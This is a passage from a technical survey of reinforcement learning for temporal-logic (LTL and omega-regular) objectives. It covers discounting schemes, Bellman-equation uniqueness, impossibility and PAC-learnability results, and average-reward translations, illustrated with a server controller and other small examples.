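
In the first row, the two factors are equal, and the scheme is ordinary discounting multiplied by 0.01. The policies switch order at a γ of about 0.9989. In the last row, time between acceptances is not discounted, and both values equal the satisfaction probabilities.

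Raising both factors towards one is not enough by itself. Bozkurt and colleagues also require the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γB) to tend to zero, and prove that the value of every fixed policy then tends to its satisfaction probability. The reason for the extra condition is visible in their lower bound for an accepting state to which a run keeps returning. If n is the average number of steps between returns, not counting the accepting one, the value is at least

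1 / (1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γB) − n(1 − γ)).

With n = 9, γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, this is 0.918. With n = 999 and the same factors, it is only about 0.09, and the true value is hardly higher. A policy that is certain to accept, but only every thousandth step, would again have a lower value than *b*. The right factors therefore depend on how many steps a good policy takes between acceptances, which the designer usually doesn't know before training.

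In their experiments on 5-by-5 grids, Bozkurt and colleagues set γB to 0.9999 and γ to 0.999999, so the ratio of 1 − γ to 1 − γB is 0.01. With these discount factors, a policy that is certain to accept every hundred steps or so still has a value of only about 0.5. They are probably good enough for a small grid but not for a large one.

Those experiments involved an opponent as well as chance. The guesses of a limit-deterministic automaton generally do not work against an opponent, so Bozkurt and colleagues returned to deterministic Rabin automata and added a third discount factor, γC, for states that a run may visit only finitely often. Such a state gives no reward and multiplies all later rewards by 0.99. A run that keeps visiting one every m steps on average is then worth at most 0.01m. If there are no such states, the scheme reduces to the two-discount reward. For automata with several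 Rabin pairs, Bozkurt and colleagues connected one copy of the game per pair and let the controller switch copies, but they proved only a lower bound on the probability that the resulting controller succeeds.

### Discounting only at acceptance

The last row of the table uses γ = 1, which leaves one parameter to choose. Hahn, Perez and colleagues proposed such a scheme in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020). They objected that the two interdependent discount factors do not fit easily into standard learning software.

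Their biased discount applies only when the agent earns a reward. Each accepting transition yields a reward and multiplies everything after it by ζ, while other steps leave later rewards unchanged. If the reward is 1 − ζ, a run with n accepting transitions is worth

(1 − ζ)(1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − ζⁿ.

This is also the probability of falling into the sink during n accepting transitions in the 2018 construction, so the two methods rank policies identically. Under the biased discount, however, the agent collects some reward at each acceptance. A programmer can get the same expected value without a special discount by ending the episode with probability 1 − ζ after each reward. Hahn and colleagues included both this scheme and the two-discount reward in Mungojerrie.

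Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) reached nearly the same objective in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, which combines it with a way of reusing each experience for other automaton states. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, state eventual discounting as

V = E[Σₜ Γₜ rₜ], with Γₜ = γ^jₜ,

where rₜ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, and jₜ counts the acceptances up to and including step t. The first acceptance is thus worth γ, the second γ², and so on, however many steps lie between them. A run that accepts for ever is worth γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that number gives a normalised value of 1 − γⁿ for a run with n acceptances, the same as under the biased discount with ζ = γ.

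Policy *a* now has a normalised value of 1 and *b* has 0.5, for any γ between 0 and 1. The order is correct however rarely *a* accepts. *DeepLTL* (2024) gives a closer comparison, between a safe action that leads to acceptance in every other step and a risky one that has a 0.99 probability of leading to acceptance in every step. The risky action has the higher value under ordinary discounting for every discount factor above about 0.01, but the safe one has the higher value under eventual discounting.

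Because eventual discounting ignores delay, a server controller that finishes a million jobs for A before each job for B gets the same value as one that alternates. *DeepLTL* uses ordinary discounting in its experiments because it aims to satisfy formulas quickly as well as reliably, and leaves trials of eventual discounting to later work. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) also keeps a fixed discount factor in training, while acknowledging that eventual discounting yields optimal policies in theory.

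Hahn and colleagues have the patrol robot first maximise its probability of completing rounds forever, and use ordinary discounted reward only to choose among policies that are equally likely to do so. With this objective, Q-learning found the route that avoids the wire.

### Many acceptances before an endless failure

Eventual discounting still counts acceptances in runs that later fail. Suppose the server's machine needs maintenance. One controller skips it and completes 40 rounds of serving both clients, after which the machine runs forever without finishing another job. A second controller starts with a repair that works with probability 0.9. If the repair works, the controller serves both clients forever. If not, it never completes a round.

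The first controller, which skips maintenance, has a satisfaction probability of 0 and always ends in livelock. At γ = 0.9, its normalised value is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 0.985, while the second controller's is 0.9, so the agent learns to skip maintenance. At γ = 0.99, the first controller's value falls to 0.33 and the second controller correctly ranks higher. The ranking switches at γ ≈ 0.944. If the machine lasted 400 rounds, skipping maintenance would have a value of 0.98 even at γ = 0.99.

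*DeepLTL* extends a bound by Voloshin, Verma and Yue to a mixture of formulas. For a single formula, the normalised value differs from the satisfaction probability by at most

log(1/γ) · O,

where O is the expected number of acceptances in runs that fail. This follows from the inequality 1 − γⁿ ≤ n log(1/γ). A policy that maximises the value therefore falls short of the highest satisfaction probability by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest O of any policy. If the largest O is 40, the guarantee at γ = 0.9 is a shortfall of at most 8.4, which says nothing about a probability. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.05, γ must exceed about 0.9994.

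The largest O may also be infinite if policies can act at random. Suppose an accepting loop has an exit into a trap, and a policy takes the exit with probability q after each acceptance. Every run eventually fails, after 1/q acceptances on average. For q = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the normalised value is still 0.91, and it approaches 1 as q shrinks. Staying in the loop for ever has a value of 1, so at γ = 0.99 reducing q from 0.001 to zero adds only 0.09. This matters particularly for neural-network policies, since many of them output a probability for each action and seldom reduce any to exactly zero.

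This difficulty does not arise for positional policies in a finite product. As with ζ in the sink construction, some γ is high enough for all of them, but the designer cannot calculate it in advance. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes guarantees for learning LTL objectives with continuous states and actions as an open problem.

### Several solutions to the Bellman equation

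A higher discount factor makes the objective more accurate, but it also makes the values harder to learn. Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its possible successors. For a fixed policy under the two-discount reward, it reads

- V(s) = 1 − γB + γB · E[V(s′)] if s is accepting,
- V(s) = γ · E[V(s′)] otherwise,

where s′ is the next state. An algorithm starts with some guess for V and repeatedly replaces the left side by the right side. When both factors are below one, every such update shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed proportion, so the equation has one solution and the updates converge to it.

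Many researchers had allowed γ = 1 because it removes the penalty for delay. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the Bellman equation can have several solutions when γ = 1, only one of which is the expected return. In the server example, under "always A", the product settles in the single state (*free*, *B due*), which leads back to itself without acceptance, so its equation is V = γV. If γ < 1, the only solution is the correct value, 0, but if γ = 1, every number is a solution.

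The same thing happens in any closed set without an accepting state. If all its states share the value 0.8, each state's value equals the average of its successors' values, so updates leave the values unchanged. An agent choosing between entering this set and taking an action that succeeds with probability 0.6 will enter the set and stay in livelock. The values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so a small Bellman error does not show that they are correct.

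Xuan and colleagues show that the expected return is the only solution if V is 0 at every state in every closed set with no accepting states. From any other state, the run eventually reaches either an accepting state, where the factor γB shrinks errors, or one of these closed sets, where V is fixed at 0. The condition is easy to check when the designer knows the Markov chain. In model-free learning, the closed sets are unknown, and they can change whenever the policy does.

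*Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) addresses whether repeated updates find the right solution at γ = 1. Most states have no discount, so a single update may not reduce the largest error, but a long enough block of updates does. For alternation on the server, four updates carry each state's error through the accepting transition once, which multiplies it by γB. In general, from any state outside the closed sets that contain no accepting state, the chain has a positive probability of reaching an accepting state or one of those sets within n steps, where n is the number of states. The error therefore shrinks exponentially over blocks of n updates, provided the values in those closed sets start at zero. Setting all values to zero at the start is enough, because updates then keep the values in those sets at zero.

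### Learning while the policy changes

That argument concerns exact updates for a fixed policy. Q-learning uses random samples and always takes the highest current estimate, so it can create a false value even if it starts from zero. Suppose that in one state the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or gamble, which leads to endless success with probability 0.5 and to endless failure otherwise. The first update of each estimate replaces the old value, and later updates average the samples.

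If the first gamble succeeds, the estimate for gambling becomes 1. If the agent then tries waiting, it also values waiting at 1, because that is the best estimate in the next state. Further gambles lower the estimate for gambling to 0.5, but the estimate for waiting stays at 1 because each update uses the best available estimate, which is now the one for waiting. A greedy agent therefore waits for ever. The 2018 remedy, choosing randomly between tied actions, does not help because 1 and 0.5 are not tied.

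Setting γ slightly below one removes the false solution in theory, but learning can then be very slow. In the example with γ = 0.9999, the estimate for waiting takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ updates to fall to 0.5 if the agent averages all its samples, and about 69,000 with a constant learning rate of 0.1. Kazemi and colleagues cite slow and unstable learning near a discount factor of one as a reason to use limit-average reward instead.

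They also cite earlier work on neural networks, which may not be precise enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones when their values are very close. On the server with γ = 0.999999, serving A once more while B is due lowers the value by only about a millionth. The discount breaks the tie that allowed starvation at γ = 1, but any larger error in the estimates can reverse the choice.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) shows that Q-learning can learn the probability of reaching a target state without discounting. The result assumes that no end component exists outside the states that end an episode, so every policy ends the episode with probability one. Each state then has a longest expected time to the end of the episode over all policies, and T is the largest of these times. If each state's error is divided by that state's longest expected time,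 an exact update multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/T. The learner does not need to know T. Because this factor is below one, sampled updates also converge to the correct values with probability one, as long as the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

In the sink construction, this condition rules out exactly the places where livelock is possible. Any component with an accepting transition can exit to the sink, so it is no longer an end component. The only end components left are those without accepting transitions, which include the server's loop in (*free*, *B due*) and the action of waiting in the gambling example.

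The standard repair is to shrink each such component to a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes this reduction, which merges components with no way out into a failure state, and notes that the Bellman equation has a unique solution when there are no end components. After the reduction, the agent can no longer choose to stay in a loop without acceptance. Finding the components requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

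Chang and Bansal had to shrink components in three of their nine benchmark models before training. Convergence was guaranteed only in the limit, so training could still be slow. On a model whose target lay 76 steps from the start, ordinary Q-learning still had the largest possible error after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the target. A version that stored each episode and updated its steps from last to first had no error after 215 samples.

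## Proofs of what cannot be translated or learned, 2021 to 2026

Most of the reward schemes from 2014 to 2024 have a parameter, such as ζ or a discount factor, that the designer cannot set reliably without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. In 2021, two groups examined whether a better method could avoid this problem, and most of their results were negative. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rajeev Alur, Suguman Bansal, Osbert Bastani and Kishor Jothimurugan studied which requirements can be translated into rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin studied which requirements an agent can learn to meet, by any method, from a limited number of samples.

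### Optimality-preserving translations

An optimality-preserving translation takes the states, actions and labels of an environment, together with an automaton for the requirement, and produces rewards. For all transition probabilities, which the translation is not given, every policy that is optimal for these rewards must also have the highest possible probability of satisfying the requirement. The sink construction and the two-discount reward do not meet this definition, because any fixed choice of ζ or discount factors is too low for some environments.

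Rewards without memory fail even when the probabilities are known. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can wait on the road or drive to the station and back. After its one visit, a successful car waits on the road forever, so its limit-average reward is whatever a step of waiting earns. A car that waits forever without visiting the station has the same average. No choice of rewards for single steps can therefore give the successful runs a higher average.

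A reward machine, which is a finite automaton that gives out rewards according to what has happened so far, solves the petrol station problem because it can count visits. But the 2021 framework paper proved that no reward machine with discounted reward can capture even F b, "eventually reach b", for all transition probabilities. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the theorem with a small environment. The agent chooses once between two actions:

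- *Toss* leads to b with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dead end.
- *Wait* leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to b with probability ε in each step.

For any ε above zero, waiting reaches b with probability 1, so it is the only optimal choice. Suppose the agent earns 1 in every step spent at b and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Tossing is then worth 49.5, while waiting is worth about 90 if ε is 0.1 but only about 8.9 if ε is 0.001. Tossing is worth more whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 here. A higher γ lowers this threshold but does not remove it.

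More elaborate rewards do not help, because discounted reward changes continuously with the transition probabilities. For any reward machine and any discount factor below one, let V₁ be the most a policy can earn by tossing and V₂(ε) the most it can earn by waiting. A correct translation requires V₂(ε) > V₁ for every ε > 0, so by continuity V₂(0) ≥ V₁. But when ε = 0, waiting never reaches b, so a correct translation also requires V₁ > V₂(0), a contradiction.

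The same argument rules out an exact translation into any robust objective, including discounted reward. An objective is robust if a policy that is best in one environment remains nearly best after a small enough change in the transition probabilities. F b is not robust, because waiting is the perfect policy for every positive ε and useless at ε = 0. If a translation turned F b into a robust objective, waiting would have to be nearly best for that objective at ε = 0 as well, and in the limit exactly best. The framework paper concludes that no robust reduction from LTL preserves optimal policies. An exact translation of a liveness requirement must therefore use an objective in which a tiny error about the environment can reverse the ranking of policies.

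### Average reward from labels alone

Limit-average reward is not robust, so this argument does not rule it out. The framework paper separately shows that no reward machine whose only input is the sequence of labels captures GF b in every environment, even with limit-average reward.

To see why, suppose one does. Because the machine has finitely many states, it must eventually repeat a cycle of them during a long stretch without b. Let c be the average reward in that cycle. If b occurs once every n steps, the machine spends most of its time in the cycle when n is large, so the average reward of the run approaches c as n grows. A run in which b never occurs again averages exactly c. A run in which b occurs every ten steps satisfies GF b, so its average d must be higher than c.

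Now suppose the agent can either make b occur every n steps with certainty or take a gamble, after which b is equally likely to occur every ten steps or never again. The gamble earns (c + d)/2 on average, which is more than c. For a large enough n, the gamble therefore earns more than the safe option, although it satisfies GF b with a probability of only 1/2. If the machine has several such cycles with different averages, the same contradiction follows when the agent faces this choice in the cycle with the highest average among those to which the safe run keeps returning.

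This extends the 2018 gamble counterexample to every label-based machine. The result depends on the restriction to labels, because a machine that also receives the environment's states and actions can reward the agent for staying in one loop that contains b, however long the loop is. The 2024 petrol-station paper uses this to translate every omega-regular objective into average reward. The framework paper had left open whether any reduction from LTL to rewards could be independent of the transition probabilities.

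### When a learning guarantee is possible

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee bounds how many samples an agent needs for training, which even a perfect translation would not do. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses may depend only on ε, δ, the objective and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward and for total reward over a fixed number of steps.

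Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL objective has a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed horizon H, the first H steps of every run decide whether the run satisfies the objective. Their main tool is a pair of environments for the objective F h. Each has a starting state g, a good state h and a bad state q, and the agent can never leave h or q. In g, the agent has two actions, each of which keeps it in g with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, in the first environment, action 1 leads to h and action 2 leads to q. In the second environment, the two actions swap roles.

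An agent that knows which environment it is in can reach h with probability 1 by repeating the right action, but otherwise it must see a transition out of g to find out which environment it is in. If p is one in a million, the agent has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of seeing such a transition in 100,000 tries. It needs about 2.3 million tries for a 90% chance.

The agent cannot do well in both environments by guessing, because its experience is the same in both until it leaves g. A given policy therefore chooses its actions in the same way in both until then. Every departure that leads to h in one environment leads to q in the other, so the policy's two satisfaction probabilities add up to 1, and at least one of them is no higher than 0.5. Suppose an algorithm is claimed to return a policy within 0.1 of the best after N samples. If p is 1/(100N), the chance that the algorithm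 observes a departure is at most 1%. If it observes none, it has the same data in both environments, and the policy it returns falls far short of the best in at least one of them.

The easy direction of the general theorem applies when the first H steps of a run always determine whether it satisfies the objective. The designer can then store those steps in the state and give a reward of 1 at step H if the run satisfies the objective. The result is an ordinary finite-horizon problem, for which PAC algorithms exist.

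For the hard direction, suppose that no fixed H is enough. Then there are undecided histories of every length, meaning histories that some continuations make satisfy the objective and others make violate it. A deterministic automaton for the objective has finitely many states, so a long enough undecided history visits some state twice, which gives a loop where the objective stays undecided. Both environments in the pair use this loop. In each round, the agent chooses one of two actions and leaves the loop with probability p. If it leaves, the right action leads to a satisfying continuation and the wrong one to a violating continuation, so the calculation for F h applies unchanged.

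The theorem rules out a PAC guarantee for every liveness property that a run can violate, including F b, GF b and the server's requirement GF a ∧ GF b. Every finite history has a continuation that satisfies a given liveness property, so if the first H steps always decided the property, every run would satisfy it.

Safety requirements with no time limit have the same problem. Suppose an agent must stay in one state forever, and one of its two actions has a tiny probability of moving it elsewhere. The agent has to observe that rare event to know which action to avoid. The framework paper proved the impossibility for safety requirements at about the same time.

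Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms for LTL on their pair of environments. The lower they set p, the more samples the algorithms needed to reliably learn a nearly optimal policy, as the theorem predicts.

### Learnable stand-ins

Some of those algorithms have PAC guarantees for the rewards they actually maximise. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every positive error, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps differ in value by at most that error. The two-discount reward of Bozkurt and colleagues meets this condition if both discount factors are below one. If the larger factor is 0.99, what happens after step 230 can change the return by at most 0.1.

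This guarantee can be almost useless. In the pair of environments with p equal to one in a million, the agent takes a million steps on average to leave g. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about 0.0001 for always choosing the right action and 0 for always choosing the wrong one. Both policies are nearly optimal for the discounted objective, so a PAC algorithm may return either, although one reaches h with certainty and the other never does. Yang and colleagues call such objectives "LTL-in-the-limit" because they match the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

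Eventual discounting does not discount the steps between acceptances, so it is not continuous in this sense. Two runs can be identical for a million steps without an acceptance, after which one accepts forever and the other never does. Leaving those steps undiscounted preserves more of the meaning of "eventually", but it also removes the guarantee.

### Adding knowledge of the environment

The impossibility proof lets p depend on the number of samples, so a user who can rule out very small values of p can get a guarantee for the original objective. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) presented a PAC algorithm for temporal logic seven years before the impossibility proofs. Its sample bound includes a finite time horizon, and the algorithm requires the set of possible transitions in advance.

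Later methods require only a lower bound, usually written p_min, on the probability of every possible transition. They use it mainly to identify end components. Suppose an agent has been moving around a set of states and has never left it. If an action could lead out of the set, it would do so with probability at least p_min on each try, so the chance of not seeing this in n tries is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, 459 tries of each action reduce this chance to at most 1%. With a p_min of one in a million, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million tries.

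Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, use this test with a guess in place of a known p_min and halve the guess at each stage. From some stage on, their algorithm returns only optimal policies, but the user cannot know when it has reached that stage. On a benchmark based on the dining philosophers, a classic problem in which processes compete for shared resources, the policy was optimal from the second stage, but the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot certify that an agent can reach its target with probability one, although a certificate is possible when p_min is known.

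*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces p_min with the recurrence time, a measure of how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour. For a fixed policy, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed set at least twice. For an environment, it is the longest recurrence time of any positional policy. After T steps, an observer can usually tell which closed set the run has settled in, and hence whether it is in livelock.

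The ω-PAC algorithm builds a model of the product of the environment and the automaton. It treats a state–action pair as known after k samples. Until then, it treats the pair as leading to guaranteed success, so the agent explores it. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs it for T steps and updates the counts. It stops when the current policy can reach only known pairs within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best one. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

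Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives a k of about 71 million, and the algorithm took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, although the theorem guaranteed only a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best.

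They also give an upper limit on T for users who know only p_min. On the grid, where the smallest transition probability is 0.2, that limit is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. Knowing p_min alone therefore makes a guarantee possible in principle, but it can require an absurd number of samples. The requirement GF b keeps its full meaning under either assumption, but the user loses any guarantee for environments in which progress depends on rarer events, or takes longer to show, than the supplied number allows.

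### Limiting the expected distance

*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) gives an algorithm that looks for the policy most likely to reach a target among those whose expected conditional distance is at most ℓ. A policy's expected conditional distance is the average number of steps it takes to reach the target, with runs that never reach it counted as zero. The user can choose ℓ without knowing anything about the environment. The number of samples the algorithm needs is polynomial in ℓ, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/ε.

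They also prove that some dependence on this distance is unavoidable. In their example, the agent takes about ℓ steps to reach the only state where it has a choice. One of the two actions there leads to the target and the other to a trap, and the agent cannot learn which is which before it arrives. The distance can be very large in simple environments. In a chain where each step forward succeeds with probability p and a failure sends the agent back to the start, the distance is at least p^(1 − |S|), where |S| is the number of states. With 11 states and p = 1/2, that is at least 1,024 steps.

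If ℓ is at least as large as the distance of some optimal policy, the guarantee applies to F b itself. If ℓ is smaller, the best policy within the limit may abandon some runs for good. Suppose the only route to b takes 100 steps and always succeeds, and the user sets ℓ to 50. Always taking this route would exceed the limit. But failed runs count as zero, so a policy that takes the route half the time and gives up otherwise has an average of exactly 50. This is the best policy the limit allows, yet it fails to reach b in half of all runs.

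The theorem covers reaching a target once. For GF b, the agent must first find the states from which it can make b recur with probability one, and then reach them. The set of those states depends on which transitions are possible, so the agent again faces the problem of events too rare to observe.

### The cost of recurrence

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) measures this extra cost. A recurrence objective requires the agent to visit a set of states infinitely often. The constrained version adds a second set and a probability threshold. The learner has a generous form of access, a generative model, which lets it sample any action in any state without having to travel there. Even so, the number of samples per state–action pair must grow at least in proportion to

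1/p + B/ε²,

where p is a lower bound on the transition probabilities and B is a bound on the time a run spends in passing before it settles. The paper's algorithm nearly matches this lower bound.

The second term comes from learning to reach a target, and the first from identifying end components. Suppose a loop passes through b in every round, and in each round the agent slips into a trap with probability β. If β is zero, staying in the loop satisfies GF b with certainty. If β is one in a million, the agent completes about a million rounds on average but eventually fails with probability one. If the alternative succeeds with probability 1/2, staying in the loop is better only when β is exactly zero, which an estimate that β is below 0.001 cannot establish.

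Accepting a larger error reduces the number of samples needed to learn to reach a target, but it hardly helps here. The paper proves that the 1/p term remains even if the learner only has to come within 1/8 of the best policy and may fail a quarter of the time. With B = 10, ε = 0.1 and a p of one in a million, the first term, 1/p, is a million and the second is 1,000. A learner that stops after a few thousand samples may therefore have learned very well how to reach the loop but not whether the loop lasts.

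### Discounted temporal logic

The other way to avoid the theorem is to change the objective. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a logic that has the same formulas as LTL but gives each run a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. Each operator has a discount factor λ below one. If p first holds at step n, F p has the value λⁿ, which is higher the sooner p holds. If p first fails at step n, G p has the value 1 − λⁿ, which is higher the later p fails.

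Alur and colleagues prove that this logic has a PAC algorithm. The agent only needs to plan for T steps, where T is at least log ε / log λ for the largest discount factor λ in the formula, because later events can change the value by at most ε. If all operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine reproduces the value exactly, and some policy with finite memory is optimal. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In their example, the agent has to remember how long it spent in the first state to decide how long to stay in the second.

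The nested formula GF b shows how the discounts affect liveness. Its value is 1 minus the largest value of λⁱ(1 − λᵈ) over all steps i, where d is the wait from step i to the next b. If no b follows step i, the term for that step is λⁱ. The table applies this calculation to three runs of the server, with λ = 0.99 for both operators.

| When the server finishes jobs for B | GF b in ordinary LTL | Discounted value |
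|---|---|---|
| Every four steps, for ever | Satisfied | 0.970 |
| Every four steps for 400 steps, then never again | Violated | 0.970 |
| Not for 400 steps, then every four steps for ever | Satisfied | 0.018 |

The first two runs have the same value because the largest number in the formula comes from the short wait at the start, and starvation that begins after step 350 does not produce a larger one. A controller that serves B for a few minutes and then starves it forever can therefore be optimal for discounted GF b. A higher λ delays the point after which starvation no longer lowers the value, but there is always such a point. The third run serves B forever after a slow start, yet its value is near zero. Discounted LTL rewards prompt service in the near future, which may well be what an owner wants, but it drops the part of the requirement about the infinite future.

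### Finite traces

A more drastic change is to end every run after a fixed number of steps. The usual logic for such runs is LTLf, which applies the operators of LTL to finite sequences. If the horizon is known, every LTLf requirement is finitary, so it has a PAC guarantee and an optimality-preserving translation that gives a reward of 1 at the last step if the run satisfies the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that this is often enough in practice, for example when a robot has to reach several places or avoid obstacles for a limited time.

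Formulas for recurring tasks lose their intended meaning on finite sequences. Alur and colleagues point out that GF p and FG p then both mean only that p holds at the last step. On the server with a horizon of 80 steps, a controller satisfies GF b if it serves A for 77 steps, then starts B's only job and finishes it at step 80. A controller that serves B every four steps violates GF b if it finishes a job for A at step 80.

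A designer who wants regular service must therefore write it into the formula, for example by requiring a job for B in every block of ten steps until the horizon. This rules out starvation during the run but does not constrain the controller if it continues afterwards. Removing the horizon while keeping the ten-step deadline does not restore the guarantee, because the requirement becomes a safety property that must hold forever. Whether a policy meets it can again depend on an event too rare to appear in training.

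## Translations to long-run average reward, 2022 to 2026

Limit-average reward gives every step the same weight, so no finite part of a run affects it. The same is true of whether a run satisfies a requirement such as GF b. Suppose the agent can never leave a target once it gets there, and each step at the target earns 1 while all other steps earn 0. A run then averages 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it does not, so a policy's expected average reward equals its probability of reaching the target.

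The 2018 sink construction used this fact, but it also needed ζ, which the designer cannot set reliably in advance. Later researchers looked for average rewards that work for all transition probabilities.

### Full reward for idling

Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside an accepting end component can leave an agent in livelock. The reward is a natural first attempt because an agent inside such a component can satisfy the requirement with certainty. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows the problem with a two-state example in which the task is to visit s₁ infinitely often. In state s₀, action b keeps the agent where it is and action a takes it to s₁, from which it returns to s₀. Both states belong to the accepting end component, so every step earns 1. An agent that always chooses b therefore gets the highest possible average reward, 1, even though it is in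 livelock and never visits s₁.

The server has the same problem. All six states of its product form an accepting end component, so the controller would receive a reward of 1 per step whatever it did, even if it starved B.

Rewarding only the required event does not work either. In another example from the same paper, the agent can take a risky action that leads with probability p₁ to a loop where the event occurs at every step. Or it can wait in the starting state, which it leaves with probability 1 − p₂ at each step. Whenever it leaves, the event occurs and the agent returns. If p₁ and p₂ are both 1, only the risky action satisfies the requirement, so the reward for a step in the loop must be higher than for a step of waiting. If both are slightly below 1, waiting satisfies the requirement with certainty and the risky action does not, but under the same rewards the risky action still has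 the higher average reward. No fixed reward for single steps can be right in both cases, even if it depends on the state and the action, so the reward must also depend on earlier steps.

### Committing to one way of accepting

The 2024 solution rewards one fixed way of satisfying the requirement. It uses what the paper calls simple accepting end components, which permit only one action in each state. An agent that keeps taking the permitted actions visits every state of such a component infinitely often with probability one, so it cannot idle.

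Every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find one, the designer takes a state with several actions, keeps one that starts a path to an accepting state, and removes the others along with any states the agent can no longer reach. Repeating this leaves one action per state.

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The translation lists enough simple components to cover every state that belongs to one. If a state belongs to several, the first on the list determines the permitted action. The reward machine tracks the state of the automaton and gives a reward of 1 for each step that starts in a listed component. If the agent takes an action there that isn't permitted, the machine moves to a sink state and gives no reward from then on.

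The server has only one simple accepting component, the four-state cycle in which it alternates between the clients. The table shows the average reward per step of three policies under each scheme.

| Policy | GF a ∧ GF b | 1 per step in an accepting component | 1 per accepting transition | 1 per step while committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Violated | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | Satisfied | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
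| Two jobs for A, then one for B | Satisfied | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last policy satisfies the requirement but earns no reward in the long run, because it departs from the chosen cycle. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the requirement. But the translation can exclude a policy the owner would have been happy with.

The proof rests on two inequalities:

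- A policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability. A run averages 1 only if it stays in a simple component forever, and with probability one such a run satisfies the requirement. All other runs average 0.
- For every policy, there is another whose average reward is at least the first one's satisfaction probability. It copies the first policy until it enters a simple component and then takes the permitted actions.

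The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and any policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes satisfaction probability. If a policy's average reward is within some margin of the best, such as 0.05, its satisfaction probability is within the same margin of the best.

### A record of transitions

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the reward machine has to work out the components during the run. It records every transition of the product that has occurred so far and chooses simple components as if no other transitions existed. Rewards stop when the agent takes an action other than the permitted one and the resulting transition is already recorded. Any new transition restarts the rewards, because it may change the components.

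Under alternation, the server earns nothing in the first four steps, because the record does not yet contain a complete cycle, and 1 per step from the fifth step on. Under "always A", the record only ever contains the first step and the loop in (*free*, *B due*). That loop is not accepting, so the server never earns anything.

The record can be wrong for a long time. If each step in a loop has a one-in-a-million chance of leading into a trap, the machine may give full reward for a million steps in the loop. But an agent that stays in the loop eventually falls into the trap with probability one, and the reward it collected before then does not affect the limit average. The translation can therefore be exact without a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

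The main theorem is that this construction preserves optimal policies for every omega-regular requirement. This does not contradict the negative result of 2021, because that result applies to machines that receive only labels, and the 2024 machine also receives states and actions.

The machine's drawback is its size, because it needs a separate state for each set of transitions it might have recorded. The server's product has eight possible transitions, so there are up to 2⁸ = 256 sets. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions, three possible outcomes per action and a three-state automaton has 3,600 transitions and up to 2³⁶⁰⁰ sets. When the possible transitions are known in advance, the machine needs only the states of the automaton and the sink.

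### Learning in the limit

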